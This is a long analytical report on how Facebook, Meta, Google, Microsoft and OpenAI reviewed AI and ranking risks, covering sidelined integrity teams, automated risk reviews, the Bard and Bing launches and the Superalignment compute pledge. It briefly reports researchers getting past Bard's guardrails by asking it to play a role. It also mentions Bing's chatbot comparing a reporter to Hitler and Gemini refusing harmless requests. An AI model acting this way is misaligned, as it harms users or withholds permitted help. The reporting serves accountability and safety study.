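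In 2017 Facebook created Integrity Teams of engineers and researchers to work on problems such as fake news and spam. A separate task force called Common Ground studied polarization. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020), in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, reconstructed what happened to their work from internal documents and interviews. These employees could measure a great deal. Even before the teams existed, a Facebook researcher had found that the company's recommendations accounted for 64% of all decisions to join extremist groups.

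At Facebook, every significant integrity proposal that affected ranking needed approval from engineering managers and from the public policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments. Employees nicknamed the process "Eat Your Veggies". If the departments disagreed, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, decided. Joel Kaplan, the head of public policy and a former deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush, had a central role in the reviews. People familiar with the process said that his team's disapproval could end a project.

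### The fate of "Sparing Sharing"

The best documented proposal began with a measurement of who was influencing the news feed. Because the ranking counted interactions, someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts had as much influence as 100 people who each reacted to 15. The Integrity Team found that these hyperactive accounts were much more partisan than average. Some were active for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested that they were automated or run by people working in shifts.

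Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system, joined Facebook in January 2017 to lead the team for the news feed. Within months he was pushing a remedy called "Sparing Sharing", which would reduce the spread of posts that hyperactive users favoured disproportionately. It would most affect posts popular with the far right and far left, and would give users in the middle more influence. Facebook's data scientists also thought it would help against spam and against campaigns like Russia's in the 2016 election.

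Kaplan and other executives objected that it could punish harmless enthusiasts. According to people who heard him, Kaplan asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop whose members shared heavily to sell cookies. He later told Horwitz and Seetharaman that he did not remember the example, but that he had worried about publishers with devoted followers. The concern was reasonable, and the engineers could have tested it by sampling heavily shared posts and counting the harmless ones that would lose reach.

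In a short meeting, Zuckerberg told the team to go ahead but cut the weighting by 80%. If the effect shrank in proportion, a post that would have lost half its reach under the original proposal would lose only a tenth. People briefed on the meeting said he also asked the team not to bring him something like that again. Uribe left within the year, frustrated by what he saw as the executives' narrow focus on American politics. He agreed that such proposals affected conservatives more in the United States, but said the reverse was true in other countries.

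The policy team's objections ended work on another proposal, a system for classifying extremely polarized content. The review process also stopped an attempt to suppress clickbait about politics more than other clickbait. Common Ground had warned in 2018 that some of its ideas were "antigrowth". Facebook later disbanded Common Ground.

Reporting from 2021 describes a similar conflict over a change that Facebook had already launched. In 2018 the company altered its ranking to favour posts from friends and family. That autumn Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook executive that the most divisive posts were now the ones that spread. His example, reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), was a BuzzFeed post about white people that drew 16,000 comments, many of them arguments about race. Facebook's data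 scientists reached a similar conclusion, and wrote in a memo quoted by KTVZ that misinformation and toxicity were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". According to Ingram's summary of the investigation, the researchers proposed changes, but Zuckerberg rejected them because they would reduce engagement.

### Measuring what the company wanted to know

Facebook's public policy staff used data analysis as well as argument. According to a passage from Hao's article quoted by techyes, Kaplan's team used some 200 traits attached to each user's profile to define groups with largely conservative interests, then analysed how content moderation decisions would affect posts from those groups. Outsiders do not know whether the team had its own engineers for this, but it could evidently get an analysis when it wanted one. It used this capacity to estimate political exposure, which was a large part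 of its job, whereas people who argue for giving policy teams technical capacity usually assume that the teams will use it to look for harm to users.

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had built much of Facebook's machine-learning system, started the company's Responsible AI team in 2018 with five people and a broad assignment to study how algorithms affect society. Some members hoped the team would eventually evaluate AI projects across Facebook and stop those that broke its guidelines. Hao reports that the team struggled to get resources until President Trump and other Republicans accused social media companies of bias against conservatives. Zuckerberg then met Quiñonero, made bias in AI the team's priority, and gave the team more people and money.

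The larger team could measure bias in many models, but it was not assigned to change recommendations that spread misinformation. Rumman Chowdhury, who soon moved to Twitter and wrote its post about the cropping audit, told Hao that the work seemed "oddly removed from Facebook as a product". Facebook denied that it had pursued work on bias to protect its growth or prepare for regulation. A spokesperson said it had built the team "because it was the right thing to do", and that teams across the company shared the work on misinformation.

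### Facebook's defence

Kaplan said that he and other executives had approved some changes meant to improve civic discussion. He said that in blocking other proposals, he had been trying to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the process and to check for unintended effects. Lindsey Shepard, a former marketing director who helped set up the reviews, thought that engineers used to working independently had overreacted to the 2016 election, and that some might let their own politics influence the product. Her concern deserves weight, because being able to measure polarization gives an engineer no special right to decide how much of it billions of people should see.

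In *Investments to Fight Polarization* (Rosen 2020), Facebook's head of integrity accused the *Wall Street Journal* of building its story on a few rejected ideas and ignoring dozens of changes that the research had informed. The newspaper's story did mention some of these changes, including penalties for publishers that repeatedly shared false news. The *Journal*'s podcast about the investigation, *Facebook Officials Shut Down Attempts to Make it Less Divisive* (2020), carries a correction because an earlier version wrongly said that executives took no steps against polarization. The evidence supports the narrower charge that executives weakened or stopped several proposals backed by good data.

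### Why Twitter could act more easily

Twitter lost little by dropping the crop. Photo sizes became somewhat less consistent, but users responded well to the trial. Facebook's proposals could reduce the engagement its advertising business depended on and anger politicians who might regulate it, whereas photo cropping had no comparable defenders.

The evidence was also more public at Twitter. Anyone could post a photo of two people and see which one the automatic crop cut out, so the company was already under pressure before META's researchers published anything. Measuring the influence of hyperactive accounts required Facebook's private data. Outsiders learned of the results mainly through leaks, so an executive who shelved them could expect less public pressure.

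These differences and the order of events make Twitter weak evidence that a testing team gains power over a product. Facebook gives better evidence about how the risk of losing engagement affects decisions, because its leaders responded differently to similar proposals. Hao reports that executives strongly supported a model to identify people at risk of suicide during live broadcasts, which required no change to the ranking and barely affected engagement. A former researcher doubted that the model could work, which Facebook disputed. The same researcher's team had proposed showing less of the depressing material to users who seemed vulnerable, and said that leaders hesitated because this could reduce engagement. (Facebook could not find documentation of the proposal.) Measuring a harm was easier than changing the product, and changes were harder to make when they would reduce engagement more.

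### Meta's automated risk reviews

Facebook's parent company, now Meta, has since changed how it reviews new features for privacy and safety. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, Allyn and Bond (2025) report on internal documents they obtained about a plan to automate up to 90% of the company's risk assessments. Human assessors previously had to approve a feature before it could reach billions of users. Now the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself verifies that it has met those requirements before launch.

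Human review is no longer the default, though people still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk or those where the product team asks for help. Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. EMARKETER cites an earlier report by *The Information* that privacy teams might also lose their authority to delay launches.

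Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to become them. Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, thought automation could reduce duplicated work and was necessary for speed, provided people checked the system.

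Meta told Allyn and Bond that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that experts would still handle new and complex problems, and that it audited the automated decisions. It also said its European headquarters would keep control of decisions about products in the European Union, where the law is stricter. Rob Sherman, a vice president of policy, went further in IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, saying that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said people write rules in advance, such as how a product must delete data, and software applies them and passes anything they don't cover to a person.

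Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, so these accounts disagree mainly about whether applying a rule written by a person counts as a human decision. For routine matters such as data deletion, it probably does, and software may apply the rule more consistently than a tired reviewer. But the result depends on how accurately the product team describes its own product. Although a questionnaire can identify a feature that collects children's data, it is unlikely to reveal that a new ranking formula will make political arguments angrier. Facebook's researchers found that effect by measuring what happened.

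In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, more than 100 of them according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. The company said technology could now handle routine work, Shibu (2025) reports in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*.

*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, by Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, Protti (2026), gives the fullest description of the new system. Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. AI now fills in documents, scans proposals and code for problems, and suggests remedies while engineers are still writing the product. In most cases it makes a first pass, and experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the hardest cases. Earlier warnings are an advantage because a team can fix a design more easily before it has built everything else around it.

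Protti wrote that the system works faster and more accurately, but did not give an error rate or say how many reviews go through without a person reading them. Even a low error rate matters at this scale. If Meta conducted 30,000 reviews a year, automated 90% of them, and missed a serious problem in 1% of the automated ones, it would miss 270 serious problems a year. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%, auditors would have to check about 300 randomly chosen automated decisions and find no serious misses.

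Later reporting suggests caution about Meta's wider use of AI, though it doesn't directly test the company's risk reviews. The Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) found that Meta laid off 10% of its employees in May 2026, then abandoned plans for more cuts in November amid a staff revolt and disappointing results from AI agents. InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of the investigation, *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), reports that major technical incidents and possible data leaks rose by 40%.

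Meta has been more forthcoming about content moderation, a separate process that deals with users' posts. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays employees' complaints that AI moderators miss nuance and remove posts they should leave up. Meta replied that in its latest tests, its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing the rules and found 10% more violations. A similar comparison for risk reviews, with software and human assessors examining the same features, would help settle the dispute over automation.

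## Microsoft and Google: reviewers and release boards in the chatbot launches of 2023

Meta has been replacing some of its human reviewers with software. Google and Microsoft still relied on people when they launched AI chatbots in early 2023, but both companies were in a hurry. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google saw it as a threat to its search engine. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, wanted some of Google's search business. Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

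### Two reviewers and the Bard chatbot

Google launched its chatbot Bard (later renamed Gemini) in March 2023. Jen Gennai directed the company's Responsible Innovation group, which checked whether projects followed Google's AI principles. Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023) summarises a *New York Times* investigation into the group's risk evaluation. Two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking Bard's release because they feared it would make dangerous or false statements. Two people familiar with the process told the *Times* that Gennai then removed the recommendation from the evaluation and played down the risks.

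Gennai replied that she had "added to the list of potential risks from the reviewers" and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who chose a limited, experimental launch. She told the *Times* that reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to go ahead.

The two sides disagree about whether Gennai made the document milder, but perhaps not about the missing recommendation. If she thought that reviewers should not make one, she had a reason to remove it. She could also have added some risks and softened others, but only a comparison of the two versions could show whether she did.

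A company can reasonably have reviewers describe a risk and senior leaders decide whether to accept it. Google's senior leaders presumably knew more than the reviewers about what the company would lose by waiting. But a list of risks can leave an executive unsure how seriously the reviewers take them, and an executive should know if the people who examined a product most closely would not launch it. Google could have left the decision to its senior leaders and still attached the reviewers' original text to Gennai's version.

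The group was already under pressure to accept more risk. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation, drew on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees. Google scored each product's readiness in several categories. In December 2022, Gennai told her group that child safety still required a score of 100%, but that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch when it came to "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias.

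The meaning of such a score depends on the test behind it. If it is the share of test prompts that a product handles properly, 85% means the product fails about one prompt in seven. A written score at least makes it easier to see when a company lowers its standard, because somebody has to announce the new number.

### What the reviewers had measured

The published evidence against Bard consists mostly of striking examples. Google had asked employees to try the chatbot before launch, and one called it "a pathological liar". One employee found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and another said that its answers on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted a note asking Google not to launch Bard. Nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed the note, and many of them agreed that Bard got simple facts wrong.

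Neither account of the review mentions a failure rate or a comparison with ChatGPT, which was already public. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. If the reviewers had put the same few hundred medical, diving and flying questions to both chatbots, the senior leaders would have known whether Bard was safer than ChatGPT on those subjects.

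Google restricted Bard's launch by putting it on a separate site from its search engine, making people join a waitlist, and limiting how long they could interact with the chatbot, Fortune (2023) reported. Gennai said the leaders had also required more training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. The reviewers' warning may have contributed to these measures, but Google had another reason to limit conversations, because Microsoft had just done so with its own new chatbot, which had compared one reporter to Hitler and urged another to get divorced.

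Google's reviewers could probably have tested Bard's guardrails themselves before launch. In early April, Fortune reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, had tried to get Bard to produce misinformation on 100 topics. Its researchers easily got around the guardrails by asking Bard to play a role, such as someone trying to convince others of a conspiracy theory. The test needed only a list of topics and a chat window. After running it, Google's reviewers could have asked for a stronger guardrail and run the test again to see how much it helped.

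Disclaimers are harder to test because they do not change what the chatbot writes. A team has to spend weeks watching volunteers use the product to see whether those who read a warning check the answers more often.

Examining the model more deeply would have required help from its engineers. In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, an anonymous source said that some staff wanted to inspect Bard's data sets and embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents words. One suggested building a tool to find out what the model had learned from its data. According to the source, Google refused because it was losing to ChatGPT. The source also said that product teams could refuse reviewers' requests for tests.

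According to the same source, employees requested reviews through an online form called CHAOS, which set no deadlines and sent no alerts, and many reviewers had no technical background. Google replied that this was one former employee's view and misrepresented how it launches AI products. The source was clearly angry with the company, so the details may be unreliable. But two employees separately told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except at Google Cloud and in sensitive areas such as biometrics and children.

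The reviewers therefore seem to have had access to Bard but little technical capacity. They had even less formal authority, if Gennai was right that they were not meant to recommend a decision.

Google's caution before 2023 also had drawbacks. A former employee told Bloomberg that engineers had trouble accessing the company's most advanced models and started by playing with other companies' models instead. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager for Google's chatbots, thought that competition from OpenAI had brought some positive changes.

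### How Microsoft divided the work

At Microsoft, different groups wrote rules, tested products and approved releases. Its Office of Responsible AI writes the company's rules and principles, including the Responsible AI Standard, a 27-page document of requirements for product teams. The AI Red Team, formed in 2018, tests models and products. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board for OpenAI's most capable models.

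Microsoft (2023) described this board in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The companies set up its procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model is first released or used in another product. A review includes "model capability discovery", or finding out what the model can do. Microsoft reported that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through the process.

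This design is partly circular. If a review starts only when a model crosses a capability threshold, somebody must measure or guess the model's capabilities before the review that is supposed to discover them. Requiring a review of every new model would be more work but simpler, because nobody would have to decide whether a model was powerful enough to need one.

A joint board could still be a stronger check than a committee inside one company, because OpenAI knew the model better, Microsoft knew the product better, and each could notice what the other had missed. The two companies did sometimes disagree. According to an agency summary in Lokmat Times, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to go slowly in adding GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023 anyway.

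### The test in India

Microsoft had already quietly tested GPT-4 on some members of the public through Bing in India in 2022, against OpenAI's advice and without the joint board's approval, according to an April 2026 investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in *The New Yorker*. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the investigation.

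OpenAI's directors did not hear of this from its chief executive, Sam Altman. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes a passage in which an employee stopped board member Tasha McCauley as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the missing safety review "just was kind of completely ignored".

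Microsoft's statements about its tests in India changed. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, "based on earlier models". This may have been accurate about 2020, but Microsoft did not mention that a later test had used GPT-4. When that allegation became public, Microsoft first denied it and then confirmed it, according to Madhyamam Online.

Semafor found that early testers had reported problems with Microsoft's chatbot, code-named Sydney, before its launch. Microsoft limited the length of conversations only after journalists published their own alarming exchanges with the chatbot in February 2023. Before the launch, reviewers could have checked what the testers had complained about and whether shorter conversations would reduce those problems.

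The failure in India differed from the one alleged at Google. Google's senior leaders received a risk evaluation, though perhaps a softened one. In India, Microsoft started the test without the joint board's clearance, so the board had no chance to approve or refuse it. More evaluations would not have fixed that, but a technical control might have. Microsoft could have set up its servers to block outside users from any model without a recorded approval. An executive could still have overridden the block, but the override would have left a record.

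Small trials need this control as much as full launches do, because a trial is already a release for the people who receive the answers. This is true even of a trial in one country, which the product team may sincerely see as a way to gather evidence for a later decision.

A similar problem arose with a later model. In the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's former technology chief, Mira Murati, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers considered a review by the deployment safety board unnecessary for the model. She said the general counsel, Jason Kwon, gave a different account when she asked him. Asked whether Altman had told the truth, she answered "No". Lenz, a site that collects evidence on disputed claims, describes the testimony, citing reports by The Verge and Reuters.

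Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer accused Altman of releasing GPT-4 Turbo, a version of GPT-4, without a safety review. This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, but Murati's testimony shows that whoever decides a model needs no review can keep it from the board altogether.

### The Ethics and Society team

Microsoft also had a team, Ethics and Society, that combined some of these tasks. At its largest, in 2020, it had about 30 employees, including engineers, designers and philosophers. It helped product teams apply the principles that the Office of Responsible AI had written, and wrote rules where none existed. A former member told Platformer that people would read the principles and say, "I don't know how this applies".

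In 2022 the team warned about Bing Image Creator, a tool that used OpenAI's DALL-E model to make pictures from written descriptions. In testing, a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, could produce images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". In a memo, the team argued that this could hurt artists' incomes and Microsoft's reputation, and questioned OpenAI's terms, which gave users full ownership of the images.

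The team proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's own work to anyone who searched for their name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither idea before it launched the tool in a few countries in October 2022. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. The team may therefore have changed the product without getting the safeguards it wanted.

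More testing could have strengthened the proposal. The team could have shown people real and generated pictures side by side and counted how often they picked the real one. A score little better than half would have given measured support to the phrase "almost impossible to differentiate." The team could also have tested how many imitations the name filter stopped, since users can misspell a name or describe a style without one, and how many harmless requests it blocked. These results would not have settled how much weight Microsoft should give to artists' interests, but they would have made it harder to dismiss the filter as unworkable.

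Microsoft cut the team to about seven people that same October. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told its members that the chief executive and the chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers "at a very high speed". One employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined. He said the team was "evolving" and that more of its work would happen inside product teams. On March 6, 2023, Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team during layoffs of 10,000 employees across the company.

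Microsoft continued to work on responsible AI after these cuts. According to Digital Trends, Natasha Crampton, who led the Office of Responsible AI, said that nearly 350 people worked in the area, 129 of them full time. She added that some former members of Ethics and Society had joined other teams. An ethicist inside a product team may see a design months earlier than a central reviewer, but will usually answer to a manager responsible for the launch date. Headcounts cannot show whether seeing designs earlier or reporting to such a manager had the larger effect.

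Dividing responsibility between two companies also complicated later warnings. In December 2023 a Microsoft employee found a way around some safeguards in DALL-E 3, a newer version of the image model. The employee reported it to Microsoft, which said to report it to OpenAI. After more research the employee concluded that the problems were systemic and called for an independent review of how Microsoft handles such reports.

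### After the chatbot launches

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* still treats identifying, measuring and reducing risks as distinct stages, and deals separately with how the company decides on releases. A special programme covers sensitive uses and emerging technologies. By early 2025 the AI Red Team had tested more than 100 generative AI products, but readers can learn little from that count about the team's influence unless Microsoft also reports how many launches changed as a result.

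Some rule-writing has moved closer to the people who build models. In September 2026 Microsoft AI, the division that develops the company's own models, published a 37-page draft code of conduct for them (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The code emphasises human control and will guide model development from 2027. Developers who write their own rules will probably write rules they can follow, but they may also avoid expensive ones, so someone outside the division needs to check the rules.

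Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that governments do some of this checking, alongside companies' own evaluations and independent assessments, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. For the most advanced models, Microsoft wants a government test to be compulsory before release. The test in India supports this proposal, because a company would find it harder to ignore a legal requirement than an agreement with a business partner.

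The former employee who spoke to Fox Business said that Google had moved Gennai's group into compliance and trust and safety teams under Kent Walker, its president of global affairs. The risk assessment then shifted from how a model might affect users to what it might cost the business. If this is accurate, a place in the policy hierarchy may not protect reviewers. Anthropic also placed its testers under policy, but they had the skills to run their own experiments.

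Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, has a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews models and an AGI Safety Council for extreme risks from more powerful systems. According to Google's published descriptions of its Gemini models in 2025, people outside the development team ran some of the evaluations. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the results and made release decisions. The council therefore has more authority than Gennai's reviewers had in 2023, and some of its evidence comes from people other than the model's developers.

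The clearest changes to either company's chatbot came after it had failed in public. Microsoft shortened Bing's conversations in February 2023. A year later, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and promised extensive testing before restoring the feature. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and was refusing harmless requests.

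### Separate rule-writers, testers and approvers

Gemini's images illustrate a risk of keeping rule-writers and testers apart. Suppose a rule requires pictures of people to be varied, and testers in another department count the groups shown. A model that adds variety to a picture of a specific historical event would score very well. Whoever wrote the rule would probably have seen at once that the picture was wrong, and could have added historical requests to the test. Testers can also show rule-writers where a rule is ambiguous, but only if they meet before the rule is final.

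Having different people write the rules, test the product and approve the launch also has advantages. A red team that neither wrote the rule nor built the product has less reason to interpret an unclear result generously. People who design a safeguard tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind, while someone else may try others, such as asking the chatbot to play a role. A separate approver can weigh the harm against the launch's benefits, which testers may know little about.

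Communication between testers and approvers seems to need the most protection. At Google, reviewers reported through a manager to the leaders who made the decision, and the dispute over Bard is about what she did with the reviewers' text. If testers could present their own results, approvers could ask how serious a failure was and how confident the testers were. The manager could still disagree in front of them. This would take about an hour of executives' time per launch, and the approvers could still decide to go ahead.

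Product teams' right to refuse a test, which the former Google employee described, is harder to justify. Google could have removed that right without merging any departments. But every test a reviewer demands uses engineers and processors that someone else had planned to use, so a rule making tests compulsory would also have to settle whose budget pays for them.

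## Compute for risk work: OpenAI's 20% pledge and later rules on resources

Reviewers who can require a test still need computing power to run it. OpenAI made the best-documented promise of compute for work on AI risk in July 2023, when it set up a research team called Superalignment. The team studied how to control future AI systems much smarter than people. It did not write product rules, and OpenAI handled the safety of current products such as ChatGPT separately. But a policy team that is promised compute could easily run into the same problems as Superalignment.

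### The wording of the pledge

In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to making superintelligent systems follow human intent, a problem known as alignment. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of compute. They also wanted models to help people judge other models' work. To test their methods, they would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether they could detect the misalignment. Most of this work requires a large, dedicated supply of compute.

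The words "to date" limited OpenAI's pledge to 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. OpenAI promised that compute to the problem, not to the team, and expected many other teams to contribute, so it could count their compute too. Some accounts overstated the pledge. The Center for AI Safety told its newsletter subscribers that the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The South China Morning Post described 20% of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which might include processors the company had not yet bought.

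*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said nobody gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

These readings imply very different amounts of compute. Suppose OpenAI's processors could do 100 units of work a year in July 2023, and the company's total then doubled every year. The table gives the share of each year's compute that the pledge would cover under each reading.

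| Way of counting | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute, in units | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% |
| 1 unit a year, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2.1% |

By the third year the company has four times as much compute, so 20% of the original stock is only 5% of the new one. If OpenAI spread the 20% evenly over four years, the share in that year would be 1.25%. Someone who expected a fifth of all OpenAI's compute would have counted on 300 units over the whole period, fifteen times as much as the 20 units in either of the smaller readings. (The growth rate is invented, but faster growth would shrink the later shares further.)

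A small share of compute can still be enough. Superalignment had about 25 people left when it closed, and 5 units a year might have covered everything they wanted to run. A team needs to know how many experiments it can run, and it can't work that out from a percentage alone.

### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded Superalignment in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's compute came from the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra processors ("flex" compute), but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then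 chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn.

The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. But a source said that the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas. When Leike resigned that month, he wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, report that he had also disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time.

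Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman, who returned after a staff revolt. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Sutskever never came back to work, and the sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. If they are right, the team's compute depended more on Sutskever's standing than on OpenAI's public pledge.

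OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied to Leike's posts. They thanked him and wrote that safety work had to "match the stakes of each new model". They emphasized testing models under development more than theoretical work about future ones. The passages that Kahn quotes do not mention the compute pledge.

It is hard to prove that OpenAI broke the promise as written. The four years would have run until July 2027, most of the compute could have come at the end, and other teams' work might have counted towards the total. On the most generous reading, OpenAI could have been on schedule even if the team had received only 1%. But no team could have planned its research on that basis, and disbanding Superalignment removed the people most likely to press the company to keep its promise.

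The evidence also comes mostly from anonymous sources, who feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about this provision and that OpenAI was changing its paperwork. Still, several consistent accounts and Leike's signed statement are good evidence that the team was short of compute, though they don't establish how much it received.

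OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into its wider research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to the change but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. A possible advantage is that safety researchers in a large division can get compute through its main projects. But they can also lose compute to those projects without outsiders noticing.

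### Quotas, queues and requests

A company can give a team a fixed quota of processors, give its jobs priority in a shared queue, or make it request compute each time. These arrangements differ most in the week before a launch. Suppose a policy team gets the final version of a model seven days before release. The team wants to test the model as an agent, which needs 24,000 processor-hours, far more than testing plain answers would.

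With a quota of 100 processors, the team can start immediately without asking anyone, but the test takes ten days and finishes three days after the launch. A quota large enough for launch week would leave processors idle for much of the year, and other teams would soon ask for them. The company could lend them out on condition that the policy team can take them back within a day.

The team might get 1,000 processors and finish in a day if it has priority in a shared queue. That leaves time to add a safeguard and repeat the test. But everyone else has to wait, and the product team may need the same machines that week to prepare for new customers. A manager can reorder the queue unless the company has a written rule that release tests come first.

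A team that has to request compute for each test can ask for as much as the test needs. With 500 processors, for example, a test might take two days. But if approval takes six days, the launch meeting will go ahead without the result. The executive who refuses a request may also be keen to launch, and the others at the meeting may never hear that the team wanted to run a test.

A sensible arrangement would combine a modest compute quota for routine tests with a written rule that gives priority to any test a release depends on. The company should also tell whoever approves the launch about every refused request for compute. The quota and priority rule would take processor time from other work, and OpenAI has little to spare. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said the company would not have enough compute even for its top two priorities, a personal assistant and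 AI that can solve hard problems for its users. A safety team competing with those projects one request at a time will probably lose often.

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated the compute needed for its new monitoring at 20% of what the monitored activity uses. The base for this percentage is clearer than in the 2023 pledge, but it is not the company's total compute. If the monitored activity used a tenth of OpenAI's processors, monitoring would need another 2%. The estimate does not show how much compute goes to evaluations before a release, or which team controls that compute.

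A grant of money is easier to check than a pledge of compute, because the recipient knows whether it arrived. OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, an independent research fund that the UK AI Security Institute created. But the company also said that some alignment research depends on frontier models and significant compute, which independent researchers often lack.

### The EU's Code of Practice

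European rules now address the resources that companies give their risk staff, but don't set amounts. The EU's AI Act requires companies that build the most powerful models to work out what harm these could do and take steps to limit it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to meet these duties. Companies may also demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

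Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only its Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that this chapter may indicate what people around the world will come to expect of leading developers.

Signatories to the Code must decide who is responsible for managing severe risks from their models, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They must give those people appropriate staff, money, information and compute, and their management bodies must oversee the allocation. The Code sets no minimum, such as a share of total compute or a number of engineers per model. A single figure would suit some companies badly, but without one, executives make the first judgment about what is "appropriate", and they have other uses for the same processors.

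The Code is more specific about who should do what. A large signatory can satisfy it by making the executives who run research and products manage the risks of their own work. At least one other executive, with no responsibility for research or products, must support and monitor them. A board committee or similar body oversees the whole system, and someone such as a head of internal audit checks whether it is adequate. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements.

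Product policy staff have no guaranteed role in this structure. They would benefit from the provision on resources only if their company made them responsible for some of the risks it covers. Much of their work, such as setting rules for erotica or for advice about eating disorders, would probably fall outside the provision.

A testing team may get more help from the Code's reporting requirements. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must write a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to proceed. The report must describe the access and other resources the company gave its internal evaluation teams, and include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation so that readers can interpret the results themselves. A company that gave its testers only two days and a handful of processors would have to disclose this to the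 AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

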